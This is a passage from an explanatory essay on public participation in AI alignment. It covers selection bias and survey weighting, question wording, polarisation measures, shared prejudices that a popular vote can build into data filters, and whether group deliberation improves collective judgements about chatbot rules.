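*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored democratic approaches to alignment but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully. The four projects support this conclusion. Beltoft and colleagues recommend that any proposal state how much power it gives citizens, using the planner Sherry Arnstein's scale, which runs from staged participation, through consultation with no duty to act, to real control. OpenAI's survey was consultation on this scale. Huang and colleagues gave voters more influence over the experimental model, but the researchers decided which statements were eligible and how to count the votes.

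### Who answers, and what they are asked

A count can be accurate and still misrepresent the public if people with certain views are more likely to answer. Suppose 10 per cent of the population want the sermons removed, and they care so much that they are five times as likely as everyone else to take part. Their share of the respondents would be:

(0.10 × 5) / (0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1) = 36%

Researchers can partly correct for this by weighting each respondent:

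weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If people over 65 make up 20 per cent of the population but only 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000, each older respondent would get a weight of 4. This restores their share but makes the results less precise, since the weighted sample would be about as informative as 680 people chosen at random. Weighting also corrects only for traits the researchers have measured. The older people who join an online panel may be unusually comfortable with technology, and giving them more weight would not add the views of older people who are less comfortable with it.

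All four projects had this problem in some form. Kirk and colleagues report that their English-speaking sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English, along with its other requirements, introduced selection bias.

The wording of a question can affect the results as much as the choice of participants. One starting statement in Huang and colleagues' project was that the AI should protect free speech and not engage in "censorship", even when faced with harmful or offensive content. The word "censorship" encourages agreement because few people like to think of themselves as censors. "The AI should repeat offensive remarks if a user asks" would test a similar view in less flattering terms. A developer could give each version to a random half of the participants and distrust any result that differed between the two halves.

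People also tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them, especially if it sounds virtuous. Huang and colleagues measured how divided people were over each statement:

polarisation = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

If 80 per cent agree, 5 per cent disagree and the rest pass, the score is 0.25, which was also the median in Huang and colleagues' data. They take the low scores as a sign of common ground across partisan divides, and some of the scores probably do reflect it. But agreement that an AI should be "respectful" is as easy to reach as the agreement in published AI principles, and they concede that people may accept a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

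Concrete examples avoid some of this vagueness, but people may judge them without considering the wider consequences. OpenAI gives the example of participants who judge whether a chatbot should write erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. The choice of examples also affects the result. In PRISM, people talked more about abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked to discuss something controversial, and more about recipes and travel when the subject was left open. Each set of conversations would give a developer a different impression of what people want from a chatbot.

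### Prejudices that nearly everyone shares

Representative samples and fair counting rules offer little protection against a mistake that most people make. Suppose the public votes on the statement "The AI should learn from proper English", and 90 per cent of each of two opinion groups agree. The statement's group-aware consensus would be 0.81, well above the threshold that Huang and colleagues used. The developer might then build a filter that removes harmless writing in African American English, although hardly any voters intended this.

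The researchers' moderation would probably not have caught this statement, because it isn't openly hateful. Stricter moderation might, but it would shift more of the decision from the public to the researchers. A better safeguard would be to show participants what the rule does before the final vote. If they learned that the filter removed a quarter of one community's harmless writing and 5 per cent of everybody else's, some would withdraw their support. The others would at least know what they were choosing, but the community would still need to be protected by limits set independently of the vote.

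Some shared errors are about facts, and expert witnesses could correct them before the vote. Kirk and colleagues add that short-sightedness or a lack of information may also lead people to want things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that seem human.

### Whether discussion helps

Participants in these projects gave their judgements individually. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting people deliberate could produce a more reflective public voice. Discussion can correct factual mistakes and bring out reasons that a vote does not record. The preacher could explain that he wants a model to describe his faith accurately and not to recommend it to patients, which might persuade someone who had voted to remove his sermons.

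Discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie describe an experiment in Colorado in which liberals discussed political issues with other liberals, and conservatives with other conservatives. Both sides became more extreme, and differences of opinion within the groups shrank. A developer who saw only one side's results might mistake them for a considered consensus. Mixed groups should reduce this risk, though confident speakers may still dominate them.

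Software can help groups draft a common position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote statements for small groups in the United Kingdom discussing divisive issues. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is encouraging, but a group can become less divided without becoming more correct. If a company used its own model to draft the rules for its next one, the first model's biases could carry over, as they can when it selects training data.

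The briefing before a discussion creates a similar problem. Frazier would give his council three months of training on AI, with materials compiled by experts in government and industry. Companies would therefore help decide what is taught to the council that governs their models. Letting the companies' critics and groups harmed by filters write part of the materials would reduce that influence.

A developer could test whether deliberation improves a selection criterion by randomly dividing participants into two halves. One half would vote on a proposed filter immediately, and the other would first discuss its measured effects in mixed groups. Both would then see a sample of the documents their chosen filter kept and removed, and say whether this was what they had wanted. If those who deliberated were satisfied more often and gave fewer reasons based on factual mistakes, that would be good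 evidence that the discussion was worth the time.
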